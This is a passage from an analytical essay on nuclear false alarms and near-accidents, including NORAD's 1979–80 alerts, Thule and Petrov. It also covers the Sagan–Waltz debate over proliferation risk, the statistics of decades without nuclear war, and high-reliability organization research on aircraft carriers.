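On 28 October, the day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba, radar operators warned that a nuclear missile from the island was about to hit Tampa, Florida. They reported this to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for warning of an attack. The military had set up their radar system during the crisis to face Cuba. A technician had put a training tape into the live system, and the operators took the simulated attack for a real one. NORAD's officers discovered the mistake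 only after the predicted time of impact had passed without an explosion. The false alarm came from an unforeseen interaction of the kind Perrow described, between an emergency radar and a harmless training tape.

At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers improvised a way to launch their Minuteman missiles immediately and on their own. This seriously violated the missile's safety rules, and while it lasted, the main protection against an unauthorized launch was the officers' restraint. An investigation followed the crisis, but someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. Of the three incidents, Malmstrom is the most awkward for Waltz, because even a government determined to control its weapons cannot correct a fault that its officers hide from it.

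None of the incidents led the military to change the procedures involved. In October 1973, during a brief nuclear alert over the Arab–Israeli war, commanders repeated accident-prone operations from 1962, according to Sagan.

### The bomber over Thule

The early-warning radar at Thule, an American base in Greenland, was meant as a safeguard but created a danger of its own. It was one of the radars that the United States began building in the late 1950s so that its bombers could take off before Soviet missiles arrived. In October 1960 the radar picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, which officers quickly recognized as false. The Strategic Air Command also worried that if the link to Thule went dead, it would not know whether the connection had broken or the base had been bombed at the start of a war.

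NORAD therefore installed "bomb alarm" sensors at the base. SAC wanted a further check under its own control, so it kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to see whether an attack had begun. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs because it belonged to the force that SAC kept in the air in case of war. Sagan writes that nobody at SAC headquarters or in the Pentagon imagined that this aircraft might crash and one of its bombs explode. Such an explosion could have cut the radar link, set off the bomb alarms and ended contact with the bomber, so that all three sources falsely indicated a Soviet attack. The bomber, added as a safeguard, would have caused a common-mode failure of all three.

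On 21 January 1968, a cabin fire forced the crew to abandon the B-52 on this mission, and it crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the Thule base, carrying four hydrogen bombs. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium but did not set off a nuclear explosion, largely because of how the weapons were designed. Civilian officials ended the airborne alert that year, after a series of B-52 crashes. SAC kept planning to fly nuclear-armed bombers over Thule in future crises. That plan is harder to excuse than the original oversight, because by then everyone involved knew the bomber could crash.

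### Test data on the live screens

By the late 1970s the American warning system relied on satellites that detected the heat of a rocket launch and radars that tracked the missile in flight. NORAD's computers, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to SAC, to the Pentagon's command centre and to a reserve centre in Maryland. If something looked like a threat, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference" by telephone. A "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, and a "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president.

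Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that officers held 78 display conferences about possible threats in 1979 and another 69 in the first half of 1980, as well as 3,703 routine ones. Four events in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference. No one had ever called a missile attack conference.

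The first of the four came at about four in the morning on 3 October 1979. Odom (1979) described it the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Odom was Brzezinski's military assistant. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules technically required the duty officer at the Pentagon to start an emergency call to Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held off, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Perrow had noticed that successful rule-breaking of this kind goes unheard of, and the government did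 not declassify the memo until 2013.

Five weeks later, on 9 November, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD had been testing software on the same computer system that handled live warnings, and a simulated Soviet attack from the test appeared on operational displays in Colorado, at SAC and at the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

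The alarm ended because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. NORAD's officers later told Hart that they had thought it very probably false almost from the start. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that people were sceptical because tension between the two countries was low at the time.

NORAD had seen the danger of testing on a live system and recommended a separate computer for tests, but it did not get the money. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had also warned the Air Force about serious problems with the computers. GAO later complained that the Air Force accepted the deficient system anyway in September 1979, two months before the false alarm.

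Pentagon briefers told reporters that someone at NORAD had loaded the wrong training tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists still gives this simpler explanation. But NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the air force chief of staff in March 1980 that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault. He could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The State Department assured NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Sagan found that there had been none.

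Hartinger promised "stringent safeguards" against a repetition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) reports that in the same month a simulated target in a radar test registered as a real one, and NORAD called another display conference. The radar was not yet in service, so the error could do little harm, but test data had again been mistaken for real data four months after the most alarming false warning on record.

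The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the November alarm in the American press and wrote to Carter that "there should be no errors in such matters". The administration replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable, and that American forces were under reliable control. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply gratuitously insulting. He wrote privately that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

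### A faulty chip

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending test messages. Its engineers had given these messages the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980 a 46-cent chip in the communications equipment failed and randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s, so a safeguard produced false alarms. NORAD's own officers could not see these alarms because they had no display of what their computers were sending.

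During an earlier warning on 28 May, a SAC screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, according to a Department of Defense memo, and the reserve centre's screen briefly showed 9,000. Nobody had time to react, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, where officers saw nothing unusual. The SAC controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft with orders to start the engines. SAC's screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles on their way. Later the Pentagon's screen showed missiles from submarines. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no launches, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

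The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the standing procedures did not distinguish between assessing a threat and dismissing one, so the conference also triggered a further alert measure, and the Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming, and it stayed up for several hours.

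NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the error and find its source. On 6 June the error recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again. In July the defence secretary, Harold Brown, wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

This time the organization changed a good deal. NORAD gave the line check its own format and installed a display of outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feed before alerting the bombers. The separate test centre that NORAD had failed to get before November 1979 began work in September 1980, after officials completed the approvals in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) judged that these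 changes should prevent the same failures from recurring. Four years later GAO reported that the fixes had cost over $16 million and that false events were still occurring.

Sagan thinks defence officials learned too little from these incidents because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless technician instead of the system's design. His criticism is fair for 1962 but only partly fair for 1980, when NORAD and SAC changed the message design and the alert procedure as well as the hardware. They made these changes after two embarrassing false alarms within days of each other, while the Senate was investigating.

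### How much stood between a false alarm and war?

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. People had corrected the machines' mistake, and starting a bomber's engines is many decisions away from sending it to attack. GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 it wrote that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Neither the senators nor GAO describes anyone preparing to retaliate, so the two assessments are closer than they sound. On the evidence from those nights, the senators seem right.

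The best-known story from these years suggests a narrower escape. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA and defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blamed an exercise tape, so the National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979. But the hour and the figure of 2,200 fit 3 June 1980 better. That night, a chip was turning zeros into 2s, and Odom was listening to the Pentagon's conference call. Gates was retelling another man's recollection many years later, so the story is poor evidence of how many minutes were left.

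Sagan's objection is about what might have happened in worse circumstances, for instance if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. The example is realistic, because on 15 March 1980 a Soviet training exercise near the Kuril Islands included four missile launches from submarines. One of the missiles seemed at first to be on a path that could reach the United States, and officers held a threat assessment conference.

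Such a coincidence would rarely happen by chance. If each of the 69 possible threats in the first half of 1980 took ten minutes to resolve, officers would have been dealing with one for 690 of about 262,000 minutes. A false alarm at a random moment would then have had roughly a 1 in 380 chance of overlapping with a possible threat. But false alarms and real tension do not occur independently. In October 1962, the crisis was the reason Vandenberg's silos held warheads and a hastily built radar faced Cuba. A false alarm is both more likely and harder to dismiss when commanders are improvising and expect an attack.

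Another danger was that Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own screens and respond in kind, starting a chain reaction. When journalists asked about this in 1980, an unnamed defence official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Scepticism makes false alarms less dangerous, but Hart and Goldwater worried that controllers used to stray data might fail to recognize a real attack that began with some.

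American mistakes continued after the Cold War, although the better-known ones were shipping errors rather than false alarms. In 2006 the military mistakenly sent nose-cone assemblies for Minuteman missiles to Taiwan, and in 2007 the air force mistakenly moved nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana.

### Other nuclear states

The best-known Soviet near-accident happened on 26 September 1983. UPI (2019) reports that satellites indicated several American Minuteman missiles were heading for the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, received several launch warnings and judged them false. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with a handful of missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust.

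This alarm came at a worse time than the American ones. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret 1990 review in which a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983. Sagan had worried about just this kind of false alarm, one that came during serious tension. But outsiders know about it mostly from Petrov's own interviews, and nobody can say what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

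In both countries, people had caught the machines' errors. The Soviet Union nevertheless developed Perimeter during the 1980s, a retaliation system that relied on fewer people. If nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership had been lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. Russia had a serious false alarm in January 1995 because officials in Moscow failed to pass on Norway's advance notice that it was launching a weather rocket.

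For India and Pakistan, Sagan had to rely largely on press reports and memoirs. His most striking case is Brasstacks, an exercise that India began near the Pakistani border in late 1986 with an estimated 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. Pakistan alerted its forces, and the crisis eased only after the two prime ministers had spoken by telephone. Sagan argues that India's army chief, Krishnaswami Sundarji, hoped to provoke Pakistan and so gain an excuse to destroy its nuclear programme, whereas the usual explanation is that Pakistan misread an exercise. If Sagan is right, a general nearly started a preventive war in a country with unusually strict civilian control. The evidence for Sundarji's motive is mainly the word of an associate and the memoirs of another general, who wrote that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had not known of the plan. Gandhi himself discussed attacking Pakistan in January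 1987, and a defence ministry adviser argued successfully against it.

The 1998 case is even less clear. Just before Pakistan's nuclear tests that May, intelligence officers told the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to bomb the test site. The officers may have misidentified a stray fighter or an Israeli cargo plane, or they may have invented the threat to push a wavering Sharif into testing. Ten years earlier, when an ammunition dump near Rawalpindi blew up, some Pakistani decision-makers feared that an Indian attack had begun.

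Two accidents in India involved missiles without nuclear warheads. In January 2001 a plant manager in Hyderabad was showing a short-range Milan missile to the defence secretary when he accidentally touched the start button. The missile killed the official in charge of its quality control. On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan and killed no one. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. Two days later India acknowledged the launch and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. In August the air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures. Sagan's theory would predict that blame would shift to individual officers, but these officers may also have been at fault, and outsiders cannot check without seeing the full inquiry.

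India and Pakistan also appeared to be repeating the arrangement at Vandenberg. Sagan cites reports that India planned to use its test site on Wheeler Island for wartime launches. India's army chief said that during the 1999 fighting in Kashmir there were signs of a nuclear alert at places where Pakistan had tested a missile.

Almost no comparable information is public for China, Israel and North Korea. Even the American record is incomplete. The public did not learn of the false alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012, when researchers were still asking the Air Force to release its full report on the incident of 9 November 1979.

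## Can decades without nuclear war settle who was right?

Further releases may add incidents to the list, but Waltz and Sagan disagreed more about what past incidents meant than about what had happened. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Avey (2023) adds that even conventional war between nuclear states has been exceedingly rare. An optimist concludes from this record that the safeguards held every time. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan compares the Cold War to a walk across thin ice. The superpowers got across once, but that doesn't show that others can cross safely or that Russia and the United States can keep doing so.

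### Luck or safeguards?

Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to luck, because on several occasions individuals prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais reviewed the known close calls in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) and concluded that none since 1945 had come close to nuclear war.

The two sides differ partly over what counts as a safeguard. In October 1979 the Pentagon's duty officer held off on making an emergency call that the rules technically required. His restraint was part of the system if the armed forces choose and train officers to doubt a warning from a single radar, but it was luck if the next officer on the rota would have followed the rule. Nobody can rerun that night with a different officer to find out.

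Even the facts of an incident are sometimes disputed. During the Cuban missile crisis, American sailors dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, its commander ordered the torpedo readied and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In others, Arkhipov helped calm the commander, who was never close to firing. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, use this case to show how ambiguous the evidence is. They collected 60 historical incidents but declined to calculate a probability of nuclear war from them, because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war.

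The economist Thomas Schelling drew a distinction in 1960 that helps the optimists: "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." His essay appears in Air & Space Forces Magazine as *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. A false alarm leads to war only if someone decides to act on it, and fear of retaliation affects that decision too. This is a good reason not to count every false alarm as a near-war. It is less reassuring about a weapon that explodes by accident or a crew that fires without orders.

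### Waltz's replies and Sagan's other critics

Waltz replied in the joint book that the fear of accidents helps to prevent them. Kennedy and Khrushchev knew in 1962 that they could not control every ship and aircraft, which pushed them to settle quickly. His argument is plausible for the dangers the two leaders knew about, but it doesn't apply to the improvised launch arrangements at Malmstrom, which officers concealed from their superiors.

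Waltz also argued that a new nuclear state would have few weapons to look after and would guard them closely because it had sacrificed so much to get them. Jordan Seng developed the point in a 1997 article, "Less is More". He argued that a small force needs only a simple command system and a few trusted people, so it has fewer of the interactions that worry organization theorists. Sagan accepted that small arsenals have advantages, but thought poorer states would have less money, older technology and fewer skilled people to keep their weapons safe.

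The political scientist Peter Feaver, who shared many of Sagan's doubts, answered more specifically that any command system must prevent unauthorized launches yet still allow retaliation if an enemy kills the leaders. If a few people at the top hold all the authority, a surprise attack on them could disable the whole force, but if they delegate it, someone further down can fire without an order. A government can make both risks small but cannot eliminate both. Seng's small circle of trusted people reduces the risk of an unauthorized launch but may make the force easier to disable by killing its leaders.

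Two other critics said that Sagan's theory explained less than Waltz's. Bradley Thayer argued that foreign threats explain more of a state's nuclear doctrine and operations than its organizational habits do. David Karl looked for cases that should have favored the pessimists. Soviet and Chinese troops fought along the Ussuri River in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan went through several crises as new nuclear rivals. Neither pair fought a full-scale war, so Karl concluded that optimism had held up better than pessimism even in these cases.

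Knopf accepts that optimists do better in this kind of contest, but denies that it settles what governments should do. Social scientists prefer the theory that is right more often, but governments must also worry about the cases where it is wrong. Feaver observed that a theory which correctly predicted peace 99.5 per cent of the time would rank among the best in social science. Yet if each crisis carried a 0.5 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would pass 50 per cent after about 140 crises. Knopf therefore treats pessimism as an account of the exceptions to deterrence, not as a complete rival to it.

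He also thinks Waltz missed a way in which rational leaders could start a nuclear war. In the second edition of the joint book, Waltz called the advantage of striking first insignificant if it meant losing half a dozen cities. That is true for a leader who could otherwise have peace, but a leader convinced that an attack is coming may believe the choice is between losing six cities and losing twelve. Thayer replied to this kind of argument that no leader could be confident of limiting the damage enough, though a desperate one might settle for a reasonable chance of doing so.

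### What 77 clean years can show

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so Washington and Moscow have faced each other with nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war between them is the same every year, p, and each year is independent, the chance of avoiding one for all 77 years is (1 − p)⁷⁷.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 clean years | Chance of war in the next 50 years |
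|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 92% |
| 1% | 46% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 5% |

The record is strong evidence against a risk as high as 5 per cent a year. Many people in the 1940s expected nuclear war to come quickly unless governments banned or jointly controlled the weapons, and they were wrong about this. But 77 years without nuclear war are only twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent as if it is 1 per cent. Someone who first thought 1 per cent four times as probable as 0.1 per cent should still think it twice as probable. It would take about 330 years without nuclear war for the record alone to favour 0.1 per cent by twenty to one.

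By the same formula, the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly risk of nuclear war is about 3.8 per cent, because a risk that high would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time. For a technology with three clean years, the bound is 63 per cent.

Optimists could enlarge the sample by adding other pairs of nuclear states. China has had the bomb alongside the United States and Russia for 62 years, and India has been a declared nuclear power alongside Pakistan and China for 28. Adding the original pair gives 257 years of experience and lowers the bound to about 1.2 per cent a year for each pair. But some of these states were friendly for long periods, and five pairs with a 1.2 per cent risk each would have a combined risk of nearly 6 per cent a year.

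Counting incidents instead of years doesn't help much either. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents, including the Second World War, the only actual nuclear war. If the other 59 had all carried the same independent chance of nuclear war, the upper bound on that chance would be about 5 per cent. Such incidents happened about 0.8 times a year, so the bound on the yearly risk is about 4 per cent, roughly the same as before. Narrowing it would require judging how close each incident came to nuclear war, and Tertrais and Chatham House disagree about that.

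The known incidents are also an incomplete and probably biased sample, as Bennett points out in a chapter on nuclear risk. Airlines and anaesthetists have learned a great deal from near misses, but they have many to study, and enough actual accidents to tell which near misses matter.

These figures depend on assumptions, the least plausible of which is that the risk has been constant. Gavin (2020) suggests in *How Dangerous?* that the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war. Suppose the risk was 3 per cent a year for the first fourteen years and 0.1 per cent a year afterwards. The chance of no nuclear war to date would then be 61 per cent, the same as with a steady risk of about 0.6 per cent a year. We therefore cannot tell from the record which history is correct, although today's risk would be six times greater if the risk had been steady.

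Years without nuclear war could also raise the risk. In *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, Narang and Sagan (2022) argue that the long period without nuclear use has led to overconfidence and complacency. If so, the years are not independent either, since each year without nuclear use changes how people behave in the next.

The last assumption is that a nuclear war would leave survivors to observe it. If every nuclear war killed everyone, anyone looking back would see a record without nuclear war and could learn nothing about the risk from it. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, so this only partly weakens the evidence. If half of them left no observers, the evidence would favor the lower risk by about three to two instead of two to one. Not everyone accepts this correction, and it makes little practical difference here because the evidence was already weak.

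Decades without nuclear war also don't show what prevented one. In 2010 Waltz credited nuclear weapons with having "caused sixty-five years of peace", a claim reprinted in The National Interest's *A TNI Classic*. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, calls the absence of a superpower war overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than were necessary. For instance, both governments remembered the Second World War, and both could get most of what they wanted without fighting. Narang and Sagan discuss other causes, including a moral taboo on nuclear use and the small number of nuclear states.

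### What happens when researchers count wars

One way to separate these causes is to compare pairs of states that have nuclear weapons with pairs that do not. Robert Rauchhaus did this in "Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis" (2009), using data on pairs of states from 1885 to 2000. When both states had nuclear weapons, war was much less likely, although they took more risks in smaller disputes. When only one had them, disputes and war were more likely.

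Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged this result in "Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict" (2015). They noted that earlier work implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. A figure that large is suspect because standard methods can produce an enormous estimate from very little information when a group has few or no wars. Using methods better suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found that the likelihood of war did not differ significantly between nuclear pairs and other pairs. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict, apparently because states expand their interests after they get the bomb.

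Their finding doesn't show that nuclear weapons have no effect on war. So few pairs of states have had them that even a large effect could go undetected. States with dangerous enemies are also more likely to want the weapons, which could make the weapons seem to prevent less war than they do.

A 2012 reply to Waltz, excerpted by the Rising Powers Initiative, cited research suggesting that new nuclear states often take more risks and behave more aggressively in minor conflicts than experienced ones. That contradicts Waltz's claim that every new nuclear nation behaved like the old ones, but not his narrower claim about major war.

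### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Preventive attacks are common enough to be a more direct test. Waltz thought them unlikely at any stage of a rival's programme, because an early strike would achieve too little and a late one would be too dangerous.

Governments have nevertheless attacked nuclear programs early. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and in February 2026 the two countries went to war with Iran again. Theatrum Belli's *Livre : Pax atomica ?*, a review of a recent book by Tertrais, lists the operations in Iran among the events that have kept nuclear weapons in the news. Waltz was wrong about how governments would behave, but he would have expected a second attack on Iran after strikes that left part of its nuclear program intact.

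None of these countries had a nuclear weapon. Waltz's second claim, that nobody would strike a state that might be able to retaliate with one, has held up much better. President George W. Bush called a nuclear North Korea "unacceptable", but Waltz pointed out in *Waltz Responds* that the United States quietly accepted it once the country had the bomb. The contrast with Iran is good evidence for deterrence, and it also gives a threatened government a strong incentive to finish its bomb quickly and in secret.

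This secrecy weakens deterrence because an attacker cannot fear a weapon it doesn't know about. Knopf reports that Israel apparently assembled two improvised nuclear weapons just before the 1967 war, when both Egypt and American intelligence believed Israel had not yet reached that point. If the Arab armies had done better, they might have faced nuclear retaliation from weapons they did not know existed.

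Sagan's theory also has a mixed record here. He was right that a government's longer-term interest would not reliably prevent such attacks. But he expected the pressure to attack to come mainly from military officers and saw firm civilian control as the remedy, whereas elected civilian leaders ordered the attack in all four cases. The strikes all used conventional weapons, so they provide little evidence about his greater fear, a preventive nuclear war.

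### Wars that stayed limited

Waltz claimed that nuclear weapons deter attacks on a state's core territory, not that they stop every attack. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, although only Israel and Britain had nuclear weapons. Egypt aimed to recover occupied land, which Waltz had said Israel's weapons would not protect, and the Falklands were remote and disputed, so neither case contradicts his claim.

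India and Pakistan are a harder problem for Waltz. In 1998 the political scientist Devin Hagerty wrote that there was no more "ironclad law" in international relations theory than that nuclear states do not fight wars with one another. The next summer, Indian and Pakistani troops fought near Kargil in Kashmir, and at least a thousand people died, enough to meet the usual scholarly definition of a war. Waltz conceded in the second edition of the joint book that nuclear states may fight limited wars, but in 2010 he again wrote that they had never fought one another. In *Sagan Responds*, Sagan argued that the Kargil war happened because Pakistan had the bomb, which its generals thought made it safe to send soldiers into Indian-held territory.

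Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. If both sides believe that nuclear weapons rule out a major war, a small war looks safer. Indian officials also came to reason this way. After an attack on India's parliament in December 2001, the defence minister, George Fernandes, said he was not worried about using conventional forces against militants in Pakistan, because Pakistan would be afraid to escalate.

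The fighting between India and Pakistan has reached further into Pakistan since 1999, when India kept its forces on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir. In 2019 India bombed undisputed Pakistani territory, which according to Narang and Sagan no nuclear state had done to another before. In May 2025 the two countries attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones for four days before both governments stopped, and India struck air bases well inside Pakistan.

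No war between nuclear states has become a major one, and leaders from Khrushchev onwards have drawn back when one seemed near. Waltz would have emphasized this, but fear restrained leaders less than he believed, even in 1962. The National Interest argues that without a settlement, the Kennedy administration would probably have invaded Cuba at the end of October, even though it believed that some of the Soviet missiles there would be ready to fire.

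Sagan was right that nuclear organizations make dangerous mistakes and that nuclear states fight each other. His prediction that such failures will eventually lead to nuclear use has not come true, but because he set no date, no number of years without nuclear use can refute it. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), called the debate a "completely unfair fight" because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That describes the stakes well, but it isn't evidence that Sagan will be right. It would help anyone deciding how much to spend on safeguards to know whether the yearly risk is closer to 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, but the absence of nuclear war since 1949 is compatible with either.

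## Can organizations learn to handle dangerous technology reliably?

The people who handle a dangerous technology may be able to lower its yearly risk of disaster. In the mid-1980s, a group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that some hazardous organizations had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory had led them to expect. The group's founders included Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the Marines, Gene Rochlin, a former physicist, and Karlene Roberts, a professor of organizational behaviour. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, recounts that they deliberately chose organizations they already thought exceptional. High-reliability theory grew out of their fieldwork on American air traffic control, two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, a Californian electricity company's grid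 and, later, the same company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

### On the flight deck

Aircraft carriers surprised the researchers most. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) quotes an officer who compared the job to running San Francisco's airport on one short, rocking runway, with live bombs lying about and a crew of 20-year-olds. Almost the whole crew changed every forty months or so. Rochlin and colleagues thought this turnover helped, though most managers would consider it a danger. Nearly everyone aboard was learning one job while teaching another, and newcomers kept questioning how things were done, so the crew had little chance to become complacent.

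Although aircraft carriers had a steep formal hierarchy, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt operations if they saw a danger, without first asking a superior. Officers might review the decision later, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong.

The crew also checked each other's work constantly. A landing jet catches one of four cables stretched across the deck, each connected to its own braking engine below. Separate teams set the four engines by hand for each aircraft's weight, and up to a dozen people listened in on the settings. By April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* had recovered 250,000 aircraft, which took about a million settings, and no recorded error had caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members guessed that six or seven serious errors had occurred across the whole fleet in twenty years. But crews did not have to report wrong settings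 that were caught in time, so the researchers could not count how often the cross-checks had prevented a crash.

This performance depended on practice. When the navy cut one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw the risks to people and equipment rise. The performance also did not extend to everything a ship did. The *Enterprise* ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, during demanding exercises. Roberts thought the navigation bridge, which worked under more formal rules, would also have benefited from letting junior people intervene. *Organizing for Reliability* notes more generally that the researchers studied units within larger organizations, and that these units did not necessarily represent the whole.

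### Four conditions and five habits

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan set this research against Perrow's theory. He drew from it four conditions under which an organization could manage a hazardous technology safely:

- Its leaders give safety a high priority and pay for it.
- It has redundancy, meaning backups or overlapping duties that compensate for failures.
- People on the spot have authority to act, and a strong shared culture and constant training lead them to act consistently.
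- It learns from its errors, and supplements that experience with simulations and attempts to foresee trouble.

The last condition needs care where one accident could be catastrophic. According to Bourrier, the Berkeley group was interested in organizations where a single failure might end the whole industry. Such organizations have to learn from small mistakes, near-accidents and drills.

In 1999 the psychologist Karl Weick, with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, summarized the research as five habits, which Dietterich (2018) explains in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. Preoccupation with failure means studying every near miss and treating a long quiet spell as a sign of poor vigilance. Reluctance to simplify means bringing in colleagues with different training to avoid settling on the first explanation. Sensitivity to operations requires a few people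 who always know what the system is doing and why. Commitment to resilience means practising improvised responses to surprises. The fifth habit, which Dietterich calls under-specification of structures, lets anyone raise an alarm and routes it to whoever has the right expertise, whatever their rank. The US Navy adopted such practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

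A crew can also lose these habits quickly. In 2001 the submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese fishing training ship and sank it, killing nine people. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for anaesthesia patient safety, notes that two crew members did not question their captain's actions although their jobs required them to. It judges that the submarine's culture had gone from highly reliable to unreliable within hours.

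### The 1994 exchange

Sagan had presented high-reliability theory as the optimistic rival of Perrow's pessimistic theory, and La Porte objected. Four articles in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* took up the dispute in 1994. La Porte's "A Strawman Speaks Up" denied that his group had promised what Sagan attributed to it. Perrow welcomed Sagan's book as an improvement on his own theory, La Porte and Rochlin answered Perrow, and Sagan argued that the study of reliability should pay more attention to politics and interests. Mascini's *Risky Information* (1998) describes the exchange as a rigorous debate about whether Sagan had stated high-reliability theory correctly.

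La Porte had some grounds for complaint. His group had set out to describe how certain organizations worked, not to advise others, and Rochlin had worried that the label "high reliability" implied an absolute standard and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. But this defence makes the theory less useful, because a description of successful organizations does not show whether copying their practices will prevent accidents elsewhere, which is what a government with nuclear weapons would want to know.

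Mascini examined 208 reports of accidents and near-accidents that employees had written at a large factory between 1990 and 1995. They judged close workmates more mildly than people from other departments, and judged more harshly when an incident had left no visible damage and so was less likely to get anyone into trouble. In the sample he used to test this, 141 judgements concerned a subordinate and 16 a superior. Mascini concluded that the results supported Perrow's side. The results do show that reports can mislead an organization that relies on them to learn. But he did not choose the factory for an outstanding safety record, so they cannot show that aircraft carriers or air traffic controllers have the same problem.

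### Do the theories apply to the same organizations?

Leveson and colleagues thought both camps had defined their terms too loosely to settle the debate. They pointed out that the Berkeley group had chosen organizations for their good records, so its studies could not show that the practices it observed caused the success. Hopkins similarly objected that Perrow's theory explains only a small class of accidents and that complexity and coupling are hard to define precisely.

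The organizations in the Berkeley studies also had unusual advantages. La Porte himself had written that their members knew almost everything technical about their work and that their processes were fairly stable. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, since controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to have time to correct mistakes. The researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. By Perrow's reasoning, such organizations should have few normal accidents, so their success doesn't refute his theory.

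Even the junior sailor's authority to stop work on an aircraft carrier depends on special circumstances. It covers only aborting a landing, which is almost always safe over an empty sea. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Local authority works best where stopping is safe and the person on the spot can see enough to know that it is safe.

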